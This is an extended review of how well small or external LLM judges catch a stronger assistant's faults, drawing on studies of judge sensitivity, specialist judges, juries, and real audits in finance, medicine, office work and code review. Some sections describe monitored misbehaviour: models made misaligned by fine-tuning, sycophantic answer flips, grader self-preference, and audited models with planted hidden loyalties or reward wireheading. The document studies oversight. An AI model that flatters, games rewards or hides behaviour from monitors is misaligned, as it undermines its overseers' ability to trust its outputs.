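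None of these studies tested all five arrangements on the same outputs. The shop could do that with 60 replies containing natural faults and a few hundred sound ones. It would have to keep the original conversations. To get same-turn ratings, it would also have to ask the assistant to include a rating with every new reply until it had collected enough faulty ones. If the fresh conversation and the outside judge miss the same faults, the shop has little reason to pay for the outside judge.

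## Whether a small judge can catch a stronger model's errors

An outside judge saves the shop money only if it costs much less than the assistant, and cheaper models are usually weaker. So the shop is relying on a weaker model to find a stronger one's mistakes. Whether this works depends on how much easier it is to check a reply than to write one.

### Checking and producing

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives "verification asymmetry" as a reason to doubt that a judge has to be a frontier model. The term means that an answer can be easier to check than to find. For example, finding a prime factor of 8,051 by trying 2, 3, 5 and so on takes 23 attempts, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

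The judge's advantage is greatest when it is given the evidence, as when the shop's judge only had to compare 60 days with the policy's 30. A narrow fault type also helps, because a judge that looks only for wrong return periods doesn't need to know about sizes or delivery.

A judge can spot some faults without outside evidence. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), a judge read a model's reasoning without seeing the right answer and checked only whether the steps supported the conclusion. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B worked out that 20 + 25 = 45, then answered 50 because the user had suggested it. A judge can flag that contradiction even if it couldn't have solved the problem.

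But the judge often has nothing to compare a reply against. Suppose a customer asks whether a pair of boots will survive a week in wet snow, and the judge sees only the question and the reply. If it doesn't know the answer, it can only go by how convincing the reply sounds, and a strong model's wrong replies can sound as convincing as its right ones.

The judge's overall accuracy may also overstate its ability to catch the assistant's errors. Suppose the assistant answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the judge could answer 80 of the 100 on its own. The five questions the assistant got wrong are probably among the hardest, and the judge may know the answer to only one of them. If it can catch an error only by knowing the right answer, its sensitivity is 20%, well below its 80% accuracy.

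Some evidence supports these objections. According to Zhou and colleagues, *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) found that a judge's performance depends significantly on whether it can answer the question itself. Chang and Geng found 51 cause-and-effect problems on which none of their audits led any model to the right answer. The reasoning was well organised and consistent with the conclusion, so a check for contradictions could not catch the errors.

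### Varying the strength of both models

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, each as both generator and judge. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each had a known answer, which the judges didn't see. (The paper counts right answers as the positive case, so the figures here are converted.)

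Wrong answers from strong generators were much harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, caught 68% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors on mathematics but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the stronger generator's errors didn't come from harder problems. Specificity, the share of correct answers that the judge passed, was mostly above 70% and approached 100% for the strongest generators. As the generator improved, the judges became more likely to pass its answers, whether right or wrong.

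The kinds of mistakes generators make may explain this. Weak generators contradicted themselves or got basic sums wrong, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers, and it found fewer superficial errors in those from stronger generators.

If the same thing happened at the shop, a better assistant could leave the shop with more undetected faults. Suppose the old assistant gets 1,000 of 10,000 replies wrong and the judge catches 68% of them, so it misses 320. The new assistant gets 500 wrong, but the judge catches only 17% of them, so it misses 415. The judge now catches 85 faults instead of 680, and anyone who assumed its sensitivity hadn't changed would mistake that drop for a huge improvement in the assistant.

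Harder problems had a less expected effect, lowering the judges' specificity but not consistently lowering their sensitivity. Judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge that got it wrong could reject a right answer. In the hard set, 39.1% of the false alarms contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. A judge that can't solve a problem will therefore sometimes flag correct work as well as accept fluently written errors.

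Overall, models that solved more problems were also better judges. But the benefit of a better judge depended on the problem:

| Share of all models' attempts that solved the problem | How balanced accuracy changed with the judge's own ability |
|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | Levelled off at about 0.65 in mathematics; hardly changed in the other subjects |
| 40–50% (medium) | Rose steadily |
| 80–90% (easy) | Rose steadily, then steeply among the strongest judges |

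Using a stronger judge helped least when the generator was strong. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B flag wrong answers, then measured how much the share of right answers rose when the flagged ones were removed. With strong generators, the two judges brought similar gains, but mainly because GPT-4o helped little, and neither gain exceeded about 10 percentage points. Strong generators leave fewer errors to remove, and both judges also caught a smaller share of them.

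The results also support the opposite arrangement, in which a strong model judges a cheaper model's answers. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma 2 9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. The shop could have a cheap assistant draft several replies and a stronger model check them, but customers would have to wait for the check.

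None of these judges had source material, so the 17% shows how badly a judge can do when it has to rely on its own knowledge. Kumar and colleagues got more encouraging results when the judge had the source, and even their small entailment model did well as part of a larger program. But they didn't vary the generator's strength in the same way, so we don't know how quickly sensitivity falls with better generators when the judge can read the relevant policy.

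### Small specialists

Training a judge on one kind of fault may compensate for its small size. An informal experiment tried this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The generators were two copies of Gemma 3 12B, one fine-tuned on insecure code and the other on secure code. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model more broadly misaligned, so that it gives worse advice on unrelated subjects too. The judge learned to score code from about 1,800 other examples in the same dataset.

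The judge then read the two copies' answers to everyday safety questions, such as whether deli meat is safe during pregnancy if it looks fresh. Although its training examples were all code, it gave the misaligned copy's answers higher scores on average, by a small but statistically significant margin. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a prompt but no special training, didn't distinguish the two copies.

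A judge can tell two models apart without detecting bad advice. Earlier versions of the judge had reacted to any fine-tuning, harmful or not, so the comparison needed a copy trained on secure code. The result covers only one generator and one way of making it misaligned.

On code, the specialist distinguished the two copies in about 66% of pairs, and Sonnet did so in about 64%. Telling a two-point lead from luck would take roughly a thousand pairs or more. The specialist may also have benefited from recognising patterns in its training data. It passed a dangerous piece of code that Sonnet flagged, and its training data contained no examples of that type of vulnerability.

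*Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) tested an even smaller specialist, with 146 million parameters. A Claude Haiku model, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini played companions to a user and wrote 720 replies in total. Half came from prompts that encouraged the model to flatter the user, make the user dependent on it or invent shared memories, and half from matching prompts that required honesty.

For each reply, Shin asked whether the model had one of the harmful prompts ("exposure") and whether the bad behaviour appeared in the reply ("manifestation"). The behaviour appeared in only 61% of the replies to harmful prompts. The table gives the AUROC for each question. The "frontier judge" is a large model that had no training for the task.

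| Question and form of the judge's answer | Specialist | Frontier judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, judge answers yes or no | 0.804 | 0.718 |
| Manifestation, judge answers yes or no | 0.690 | 0.811 |
| Exposure, judge gives a probability | 0.804 | 0.834 |
| Manifestation, judge gives a probability | 0.690 | 0.958 |

The first two rows compare the specialist's continuous score with the judge's yes or no. A yes-or-no judge gives many pairs of replies the same score, and AUROC counts each tie as half a success. Both rows also use the judge's answer to a question about manifestation, even when the correct label was exposure. In the last two rows, Shin asked the judge the matching question and used the probability of its "yes" as the score. The specialist's lead on exposure then disappeared, and the remaining difference was within the range of chance.

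Manifestation is usually the right question for an audit of replies, because a bad prompt doesn't harm a customer if the reply is still good. Exposure would matter if the shop suspected that someone had tampered with the assistant's instructions. The size of the frontier judge's lead on manifestation is uncertain because another frontier model supplied the labels, and the two models may make the same mistakes.

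The specialist also scored lower on an unfamiliar kind of generator. Shin fitted it to two generators at a time and tested it on the third. On exposure, it scored 0.915 for GPT-4o and 0.839 for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.657 for Claude Haiku. It may have done better on each GPT model because it had been fitted to the other, though Claude Haiku also showed the bad behaviour much less often.

The specialist needed new fitting even for a related task. It was originally trained on about 813,000 examples, and one of its 14 built-in classifiers was 90.7% accurate at detecting whether a model's account of its behaviour was faithful. But all 14 scored below 0.5 when Shin applied them to the companion replies without further training.

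With yes-or-no verdicts, the frontier judge missed 64 of the 225 replies that showed the bad behaviour, and the specialist caught 37 of those. Counting a reply as bad if either model flagged it raised sensitivity from 71.6% to 88.0%, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 25.3%.

The shop would lose money by adding the specialist. If 200 of 10,000 replies are faulty, the combination would catch about 33 more faults and raise about 2,440 more false alarms. Reviewing the extra flags at $2 each would cost nearly $5,000, while preventing 33 losses of $40 would save about $1,300. The combination might still be useful for a rare but very expensive fault, or if the shop used a higher threshold for the specialist.

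### Compact juries

A jury combines the votes of several judges. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) compared a jury of five small models with one of five large models. The small models, which included Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, had 4 to 8 billion parameters. The paper calls the large jury "frontier", but all its members were open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

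The generators were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They worked as agents on 75 expert-written tasks, mostly in science and mathematics. Each task had criteria for the answer. A program checked some criteria, and the juries decided the rest by majority vote.

| Measure | Small jury | Large jury |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts split 3–2, range across generators | 28.7–32.4% | 6.1–11.5% |
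| Average cost of one verdict by all five judges | $0.0019 | $0.064 |

At these average costs, the small jury is about 97% cheaper than the large one. The saving is slightly smaller in the paper's abstract, where the small jury costs 4.2–5.6% as much as the large one. The two juries reached the same verdict on 75.9–89.6% of criteria, depending on the generator.

Small judges can give credit for irrelevant work. In one task, which was to evaluate a mathematical object, a criterion required a proof that a particular expression had a certain property. GPT-5.4 instead restated the general definitions and wrote that nothing more could be computed without further information. All five large models failed the answer on this criterion. The small jury also failed it, but only by three votes to two, because Gemma 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B counted the definition as the proof.

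The scores for whole tasks were more stable than the verdicts. Between 70% and 87% of tasks got the same score from both juries. These are the average scores across tasks:

| Generator | Agreement on criteria | Score from large jury | Score from small jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 34.1% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.9% | 49.6% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.6% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
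| Grok 4.20 | 87.0% | 12.8% | 13.2% |

Totals can stay stable because opposite errors cancel. Suppose there are 100 criteria and the large jury passes 50. If the small jury fails 8 of those but passes 8 that the large jury failed, its total is also 50, even though 16 verdicts differ. The criteria checked by a program also keep the scores close, because they contribute the same points under both juries.

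The errors don't always cancel. For Gemini, the small jury's score was 12.3 points lower, so most of the important disagreements seem to have gone in the same direction. The order of the four generators stayed the same, but Gemini's lead over Claude shrank from 15.5 points to 5.9. The high agreement for GPT-5.4 and Grok may partly reflect their low scores, since two juries that fail nearly everything will usually agree.

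Totals may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether this month's assistant is better than last month's, but an audit also has to find individual errors. If the judge misses a wrong promise of 60 days and wrongly flags a statement about opening hours, the two mistakes cancel in the total, but the customer with the boots still has the wrong information.

Looram and colleagues suggest sending a case to a stronger jury when a small jury's votes are split. At their average prices, escalating every 3–2 split would cost about a third as much as using the stronger jury for everything. This wouldn't help with errors shared by at least four of the five small judges. The study also had no human verdicts to compare with, so we don't know how often the stronger jury would be right.

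### When the generator or the judge changes

Fine-tuned judges can become less accurate as generators improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters to pick the right answer from a pair written by the same generator. The researchers sorted the generators into a weaker group, which solved 17–26% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42–50%.

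Judges trained on the weaker group's answers were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger group's. Training judges on the stronger group's answers improved accuracy on that group by 0.3 to 7.6 points. These judges stayed nearly as accurate on the weaker group's answers, and sometimes became more accurate, so retraining on newer outputs had little downside.

The shop might not have to retrain its judge from scratch. When Singh and colleagues trained the older judges further on the stronger answers, two of the three came within a point of judges trained only on those answers. The third, based on Llama 3.1 8B, was 3.3 points behind.

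New questions could be as much of a problem as new generators. Nearly all the judges did worse, by up to 10.2 points, on questions they hadn't seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions. A judge the shop trained on last year's returns questions might therefore do worse when the shop starts selling ski equipment, even if the assistant stays the same.

The study probably understates how much generators change over several years. All of its generators came out between June 2024 and March 2025, and the groups differed in strength more consistently than in age. The judges also had a guarantee that exactly one answer in each pair was right, which a judge of live replies lacks.

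Changing the judge can change the results even when the generator stays the same. Chang and Geng classified five models by how they responded to criticism. A good model would correct its wrong answers but keep its right ones. When Chang and Geng replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 as the judge, three of the five models moved to a different class.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results changed most between the two judges. With GPT-4o as the judge, it abandoned 17.1% of its right answers but corrected enough wrong ones for a net gain of 30 right answers. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it abandoned 33.3% and had a net loss of 11. Its classification fell from the best class, "discerning", to the worst, "sycophantic". GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash also fell to worse classes, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o stayed in the same class.

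Chang and Geng conclude that the weaker judge gave false assurance. That may be true, but in their method the judge's criticism also prompts the model to revise its answer, and a stronger judge's criticism might be more likely to make a model abandon a right answer. The result is clearer evidence that two judges' classifications aren't interchangeable than that the weaker judge gave false assurance.

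The shop should therefore run the old and new judges on the same replies before it switches. Otherwise, it won't know whether a jump in the flag rate came from the assistant or the new judge. GPT-5.2 cost about 17 times as much as GPT-4o, so Chang and Geng used it only for this comparison. The shop could run an expensive judge on a sample to look for faults its cheap judge misses. A person can then decide which judge is right when the two disagree.

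### When a small judge is enough

A small judge is most likely to catch a stronger model's errors when it can find the right answer in its prompt. The shop can test this by giving the judge the relevant part of the policy and asking it the customers' questions. If the judge can't answer them, it probably shouldn't judge the assistant's answers. Even a judge that can answer them may miss a mistake in a fluent reply.

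The fault should also be narrow enough for the shop to test. A specialist judge needs test cases that differ from its training examples, and good results at catching wrong return periods wouldn't justify using it to look for bad advice about boots.

Even if a small judge is reasonably accurate, a larger one may be worth its price. If b is the base rate, ΔSe is the larger judge's advantage in sensitivity and L is the cost of a missed fault, the larger judge prevents an expected loss per reply of

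b × ΔSe × L

If 2% of replies are faulty, the larger judge's sensitivity is 10 points higher, and each missed fault costs $40, the larger judge saves an average of 0.02 × 0.10 × $40, or 8 cents, per reply. In April 2026, reading a 2,000-token prompt cost 1 cent with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.03 cents with GPT-4o-mini. Even with some extra cost for writing the verdict, the larger judge could easily save more than it costs. If a missed fault cost only $4, the saving would fall to 0.8 cents, less than the difference in reading cost.

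This assumes the two judges raise equally many false alarms and that reviewers catch every fault the judges flag. If each review costs $2, one percentage point of specificity saves about 2 cents per reply, so a cheap judge with fewer false alarms could still be the better choice. The shop needs measured error rates for both judges to compare them.

Evidence is still lacking on how well small judges catch errors by frontier generators from late 2026. Among the studies that vary the strength of the judge or generator, Looram and colleagues tested the newest generators, four models in March 2026, but their study can't show which jury was right. The other studies used older models, such as Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their results suggest that errors become harder to catch as generators improve, but small judges are improving too, so the old percentages can't replace a test on natural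 faults from the current assistant.

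## What audits of real work have found

A judge's results on a test set don't show what happens when it checks real work, where the right answer is often unclear and people can ignore its flags. Researchers and companies have tried judges on answers about financial rules, medical advice, office work, software and investigations of other models. These cases differ in the size of the judge and in how people determined whether it was right.

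### Answers about financial rules

The audit in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* is close to the shop's arrangement. Twelve models, from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered questions about documents from India's securities regulator and central bank. The judge was phi4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters that ran on a local computer. None of the twelve models came from the same family as the judge. For each answer, the judge received the question and an expert's reference answer, and replied "correct" or "incorrect" with a one-sentence reason. It judged 344 answers from each model, or 4,128 in total.

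An automatic rule had already marked the same answers by comparing their words and numbers with the reference. A rule like this can fail a right answer because of its form, for example when the model writes "50%" and the reference is "fifty per cent". Converted from percentages to counts, the two sets of verdicts look like this:

| | Rule passed the answer | Rule failed the answer |
|---|---|---|
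| Judge passed it | 2,987 | 817 |
| Judge flagged it | 236 | 88 |

The judge accepted 90% of the answers the rule had marked wrong, which changed the ranking of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tenth of twelve under the rule and first under the judge. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 was last under the rule and tied for seventh under the judge. When an answer counted as right if either the rule or the judge accepted it, the DeepSeek model tied for first. An auditor who uses a judge to review only the answers a rule failed is using this last method and will get inflated scores.

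The researcher checked 238 cases by hand to see which verdicts were right. In 174 of them, phi4-mini had disagreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini had been the judge in an earlier trial, even though it was also one of the twelve generators. The researcher sided with phi4-mini in 43% of these disputes and with Gemini in 57%. On arithmetic, phi4-mini was right in only 24 of 68 disputes. Two acquaintances of the researcher reviewed 62 of the disputes without knowing either judge's verdict, and sided with phi4-mini slightly less than half the time.

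These were the hard cases, so phi4-mini's overall error rate was probably much lower than 57%. The two judges agreed on 80% of the 874 answers they both judged. The researcher also checked 64 other cases, where the methods hadn't conflicted, and agreed with 57 of the verdicts.

The sampling plan left out two important groups of answers. The first was those that the rule had failed and both judges had passed, although most of the overturned failures were of this kind. The second was the 236 answers that the rule had passed and phi4-mini had flagged. An auditor would most want to know about this second group, because a rule that accepts similar wording can let a wrong answer through. We therefore can't calculate phi4-mini's sensitivity or precision from this study.

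There are signs of mistakes in both directions. Phi4-mini had passed ten of the 14 disputed answers from the DeepSeek model, and the researcher thought seven of those ten were wrong. The researcher also checked eight answers about dates and the order of events that both the rule and phi4-mini had passed, and disagreed with two of those verdicts. People often disagreed about this kind of question, so those two cases are weak evidence of missed faults.

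Gemini's mistakes in the earlier trial were more alike. A manual check of 28 of its verdicts found three errors, and in all three it had passed an answer with sensible working but a wrong conclusion. In one, the answer was 19,000 crore rupees and the reference answer was 33,000 crore.

The rubric allowed phi4-mini to accept numbers within 1% of the reference. When the researcher removed this allowance and ran the audit again, the scores of 11 of the 12 models went up. Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 88.7% to 94.3%. A consistent judge would have accepted the same answers or fewer under the stricter rule, so phi4-mini seems to have been reacting to the wording of the prompt more than applying the rounding rule. The shop should rerun its probes after any change to its judge's prompt, even one that looks harmless.

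A software fault in an early version of the program also affected the audit by cutting off long text before the judge read it. The researcher fixed the fault and had the same judge, phi4-mini, reassess 449 affected answers. With the missing text restored, 52 verdicts changed, or about one in nine.

### Medical advice

The financial judge had a reference answer for every question. Medical advice is harder to judge because a question may have several good answers, and which ones are good depends on what is available locally. A 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* compared five judge models with six local doctors on 524 question-answer pairs from Rwanda. The best judge matched the doctors on 4 of 11 criteria, and none matched them on demographic bias. Using the doctors cost about 75 times as much as using a model.

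The failure on bias isn't surprising, because a reply to one patient may look reasonable even if a patient of another age or sex would have got better advice. The local doctors couldn't see that other reply either, but they may know which patients tend to get worse care and what that care looks like.

The cost matters because doctors can't check everything once a system is in wide use. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) reports paying evaluators $9.17 per assessment, and estimates the cost of checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers. Even at a tenth of that price, the checks would cost over $13 million a year, and at a 75th they would cost about $1.8 million.

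But a health service could get the full 75-fold saving only by accepting the judge's ratings on all 11 criteria. If each criterion takes a doctor the same amount of time, handing over the four the judge did well on would save 36% of the doctors' work. It might be better to have the judge rate every answer on those four criteria and have doctors rate a random sample on the other seven. The health service could then estimate how common problems such as bias are, though it would miss most individual cases.

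Judges can do better on narrower medical tasks. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025), o3-mini scored clinical summaries with a rubric already validated for human evaluators. Its intraclass correlation with the human scores was 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement, and each evaluation took 22 seconds. It probably helped that a summary can be compared with its source and that the rubric defined what to look for. Still, agreement on scores doesn't show how often the judge would catch a single fault, such as a wrong drug dose.

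### Office work and the GDPval grader

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a revenue forecast or redesigning a factory layout. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Experts compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader based on GPT-5 to make the same choices. This judge is large, and although it is external when it grades work by Claude, Gemini or Grok, it also graded GPT-5's work.

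The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. These figures need some explanation. A verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. If H is the expert's verdict and A is the grader's, their agreement on one item is

1 − |H − A|

A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%. The actual grader scored about 16 points above 50%, and the experts scored about 21 points above it. So the grader is fairly close to a second expert in reliability, but neither is very reliable on these tasks.

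The grader agreed less with experts when it assessed work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference, which may explain part of the drop, because the grader came closest to matching the experts' agreement with each other when it assessed models from other companies. Some of the drop occurred because the experts also agreed with each other less when a model's work was close to the professional's.

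OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python and had trouble with sounds other than speech. OpenAI still recommends using human experts and doesn't treat the grader as a full substitute for them.

The bigger problem for an audit is that the grader chooses between two pieces of work and doesn't flag faults. Suppose a model and a professional both write a budget report, and the model's report is clearer but contains a wrong total. An expert might reasonably prefer the model's report, and the grader would be right to agree. But a company about to send that report to a client would still need to know the total was wrong, and GDPval's agreement figures don't measure how often the grader would notice such an error.

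### Code review

Code review is a convenient setting for studying judges because developers leave a record of what they do with each comment. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It reads pull requests (proposed changes to a program) and comments on possible bugs. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. The reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it is not a small or external judge when it reviews Codex's code.

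Inside OpenAI, 52.7% of the reviewer's comments led the author to change the code. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people.

The 52.7% figure doesn't measure the reviewer's precision, because developers may make a small change when that is quicker than arguing, or ignore a real bug in code they plan to delete the next week. At another software company, developers resolved about 39% of the comments written by a review bot and 44% of those written by people. OpenAI's reviewer does well by comparison, although the two companies may count differently.

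#### Why OpenAI prefers precision

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some sensitivity to get fewer false alarms. They wanted to show a comment only when it was worth the developer's time, and they express its value as

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves $100, checking any comment takes $10 of a developer's time, and a false alarm costs another $20 because the developer trusts the next comment less. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct is worth 50 − 10 − 10 = $30. A comment with a 20% chance is worth 20 − 10 − 16 = −$6, so the reviewer should not post it. Comments break even at a 25% chance of being correct.

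The main reason for the choice is that developers lose trust in a noisy tool and can stop using it. If one reviewer finds 80 of 100 bugs but raises so many false alarms that developers read only a quarter of its comments, they will learn of 20 bugs. If a second reviewer finds only 50 bugs but developers read nine tenths of its comments, they will learn of 45.

The argument is weaker when someone has to read every flag. The shop pays its staff to read them, so it can use the cost-based threshold described earlier. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. When it uses automated checks to train a code generator, it prefers to catch as many mistakes as possible, because no developer has to read the false alarms.

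Earlier reviewers often saw only the lines that had changed. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, the model found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Similarly, judges in the experiments improved when they had the source material.

#### What the code reviewer missed

OpenAI measured the reviewer's sensitivity on bugs an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs, even when it used a small fraction of the tokens the generator used. But testing on bugs that have already been flagged can overstate sensitivity.

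The reviewer also found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code than in code written by people, and reducing its thinking budget hurt its performance more on Codex's code. We would expect this if a model shares blind spots with its own reviewer, but bugs in Codex's code may also be harder to find. Testing a reviewer from another company on the same bugs would help to separate these explanations. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, but they give no figure.

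#### Judging the review comments

In Uber's uReview, one model writes code review comments and another grades them before developers see them. According to ZenML's *AI-Powered Code Review System at Scale*, a software vendor's summary, the best pair on Uber's test set was Claude 4 Sonnet as the writer and OpenAI's o4-mini as the grader. Using GPT-4.1 as the grader lowered the F1 score by 4.5 points. The best grader was thus a cheaper reasoning model from another family, which is close to the arrangement the shop has in mind.

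The results from daily use are harder to interpret. Uber rates over 75% of uReview's comments as useful, and an automated check found that developers addressed about 65% of them. In a later conference talk described by AI Engineer (2026), Uber gave a figure of 67% on about 25,000 comments a week and said the system cost 60% less than a naive version. According to the same account, Uber's claim of better quality lacks a defined evaluation method. The 67% also reflects the combined effect of the writer, the grader and Uber's other filters. To learn what the grader adds, Uber would have to show developers some of the comments the grader rejected.

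Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, replaced some of its language-model filters with a classifier that selects the best of a large model's comments on code, partly to reduce cost and delay. The classifier is mainly meant to increase the share of comments that lead to a code change. I expect such a classifier to become good at predicting what developers will accept, which only roughly matches what is correct. If developers usually ignore warnings about a rare security flaw, the classifier could learn to hide them. It also can't recover a bug that the large model never mentioned.

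### A cheap judge as a tool for another model

In all of these cases, people or ordinary software decided what the judge would read. In an informal experiment from June 2026, another model made that choice. The experiment used AuditBench, a collection of Llama 3.3 70B models in which researchers had planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty or a habit of inventing citations. An agent run by Claude Sonnet questioned each model and tried to identify its hidden behaviour. As an extra tool, the agent could use the 2-billion-parameter Gemma judge from the earlier test on insecure code, which had been trained further on conversations. The judge scored the model's answers for signs of misalignment. Because the behaviours were planted, the experimenter could tell whether the agent was right.

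The agent used the judge in every run, about six times on average, mostly to confirm what it already suspected. It didn't use the judge to decide where to look. Its first call came 27% of the way through the investigation, and in 98% of the calls it chose to make, it asked the judge to score a single answer, which it had just obtained by asking a question based on its own theory. The agent formed its first theory no earlier with the judge than without it.

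The experimenter then instructed the agent to use the judge early, to narrow down the possibilities. The agent now made its first call 15% of the way through the investigation, but it also made more than twice as many calls. Rounds per investigation rose from about 40 to 48, and the cost rose by 17%. The success rate rose from 48% to 60% in a small trial, but the overall improvement disappeared with about 25 runs for each behaviour.

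The larger trial suggests that the judge's effect depended on how well the agent did without it. The agent had struggled alone to find "reward wireheading", in which a model pursues its reward signal instead of the task, and the judge helped it do so. The agent could already find secret loyalty, but the judge seems to have drawn it away from the right explanation. The judge's training had included examples of both behaviours. On two behaviours missing from its training, the success rate rose by 4 points for one and fell by 16 for the other. In 25 runs, these are differences of one run and four runs, which are too small to be strong evidence.

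The experiment also shows why a cheap judge may not make an audit cheaper. Each investigation cost about 50 cents. Claude Sonnet accounted for 97–99% of this and the judge for at most 0.02%, so making the judge free would have saved almost nothing. Helping the agent finish in 36 rounds instead of 40 would have saved about 10%, but the number of rounds never fell.

The investigating agent read its judge's scores, but it usually asked the judge about answers it had already found suspicious. The food-ordering agent's quality gate wasn't connected to its judge's scores. Even a perfect judge would have been of limited use in either case.

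As a remedy, the experimenter proposes telling the agent to call the judge only when it is still unsure after its own first attempts. Alternatively, ordinary software, rather than the agent, could have the judge score several hundred of the model's answers before the investigation starts, then give the agent the most suspicious ones. This would cost very little because the judge is cheap, and the agent would see answers it hadn't thought to ask for. The shop's software already works this way.

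### Comparing the audits

The audits' percentages can't be ranked because they measure different things, such as the rate of agreement on office work (66%) and the chance that a developer changes the code (53%). The most useful comparison is of how the judgments were confirmed. The doctors' ratings can show where a judge falls short on ordinary answers, while developers' reactions show only what happened to the problems the reviewer mentioned.

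| Task | Judge | Evidence supplied | Confirmation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial rules | phi4-mini, small, from another family | Question and reference answer | One researcher on 238 cases; two other people on 62 of them | Overturned 90% of the rule's failures; right in 43% of disputes with Gemini |
| Medical advice in Rwanda | Best of five models | Question-answer pairs | Six local doctors | Matched the doctors on 4 of 11 criteria; about 75 times cheaper |
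| Clinical summaries | o3-mini, a budget model | Summaries and a validated rubric | Human evaluators | Correlation of 0.82 with human scores |
| Office work (GDPval) | Based on GPT-5, large | Two pieces of work to compare | Experts in the same occupation | 66% agreement, against 71% between experts |
| Code review at OpenAI | Same underlying model as Codex, large | Whole repository, with the ability to run code | Whether developers changed the code | 52.7% of comments led to a change |
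| Investigating altered models | Gemma 2 2B, small, from another family | Answers that the agent chose to send | Behaviours planted in advance | No overall gain in success and no saving |

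## Faults that a calibrated judge still misses

Some faults will still get through even if the shop shows its judge the policy, uses an outside model so that the assistant doesn't grade itself, measures the judge's error rates on probes and corrects its scores. A sensitivity of 80% is an average across kinds of fault, so the judge may catch nearly every wrong date but almost no missing conditions. These misses don't even out over time, because the judge will pass the same kind of bad reply every day.

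### Agreeing too easily

Jain and colleagues tested 14 judges on feedback about student programs, and most missed over three quarters of the wrong comments. They call this "agreeableness bias" but don't establish its cause. The prompt may have contributed, because it attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant and the only verdict in its worked example is "valid". But other studies have found the same leniency with other prompts, so the wording is unlikely to be the only cause. Ordinary probes reveal this bias if enough of them are faulty.

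Jain and colleagues first tried a majority vote of all 14 judges, which caught only 19.2% of the wrong comments because most of the judges were lenient. They then flagged a comment whenever at least four judges objected, which they call a "minority veto". Sensitivity rose to 30.9%, with a specificity of 95.5%. Out of 1,000 comments, 75 of them wrong, the veto would catch 23 and raise about 42 false alarms. No voting rule could have caught every wrong comment, because about 26% of them got past all 14 judges (the figure is 29% in one caption).

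About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were unusable, often because the judge had misquoted the comment it was assessing. The majority vote's largest error in estimating a generator's share of sound comments was 14.8 percentage points. Repairing some of the unusable verdicts cut this to 4.8 points. The veto's largest error was 2.8 points, but the researchers chose its threshold of four using the same human labels.

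Their second remedy estimates how often each generator is wrong, but it can't tell a student which comments are wrong. A regression uses the 196 flag rates from 14 judges and 14 generators to estimate 42 unknowns: each generator's fault rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Human labels for some generators anchor the estimates. With no labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, worse than the voting methods, but with labels for five generators, the largest error on the sixth fell to 1.2 points.

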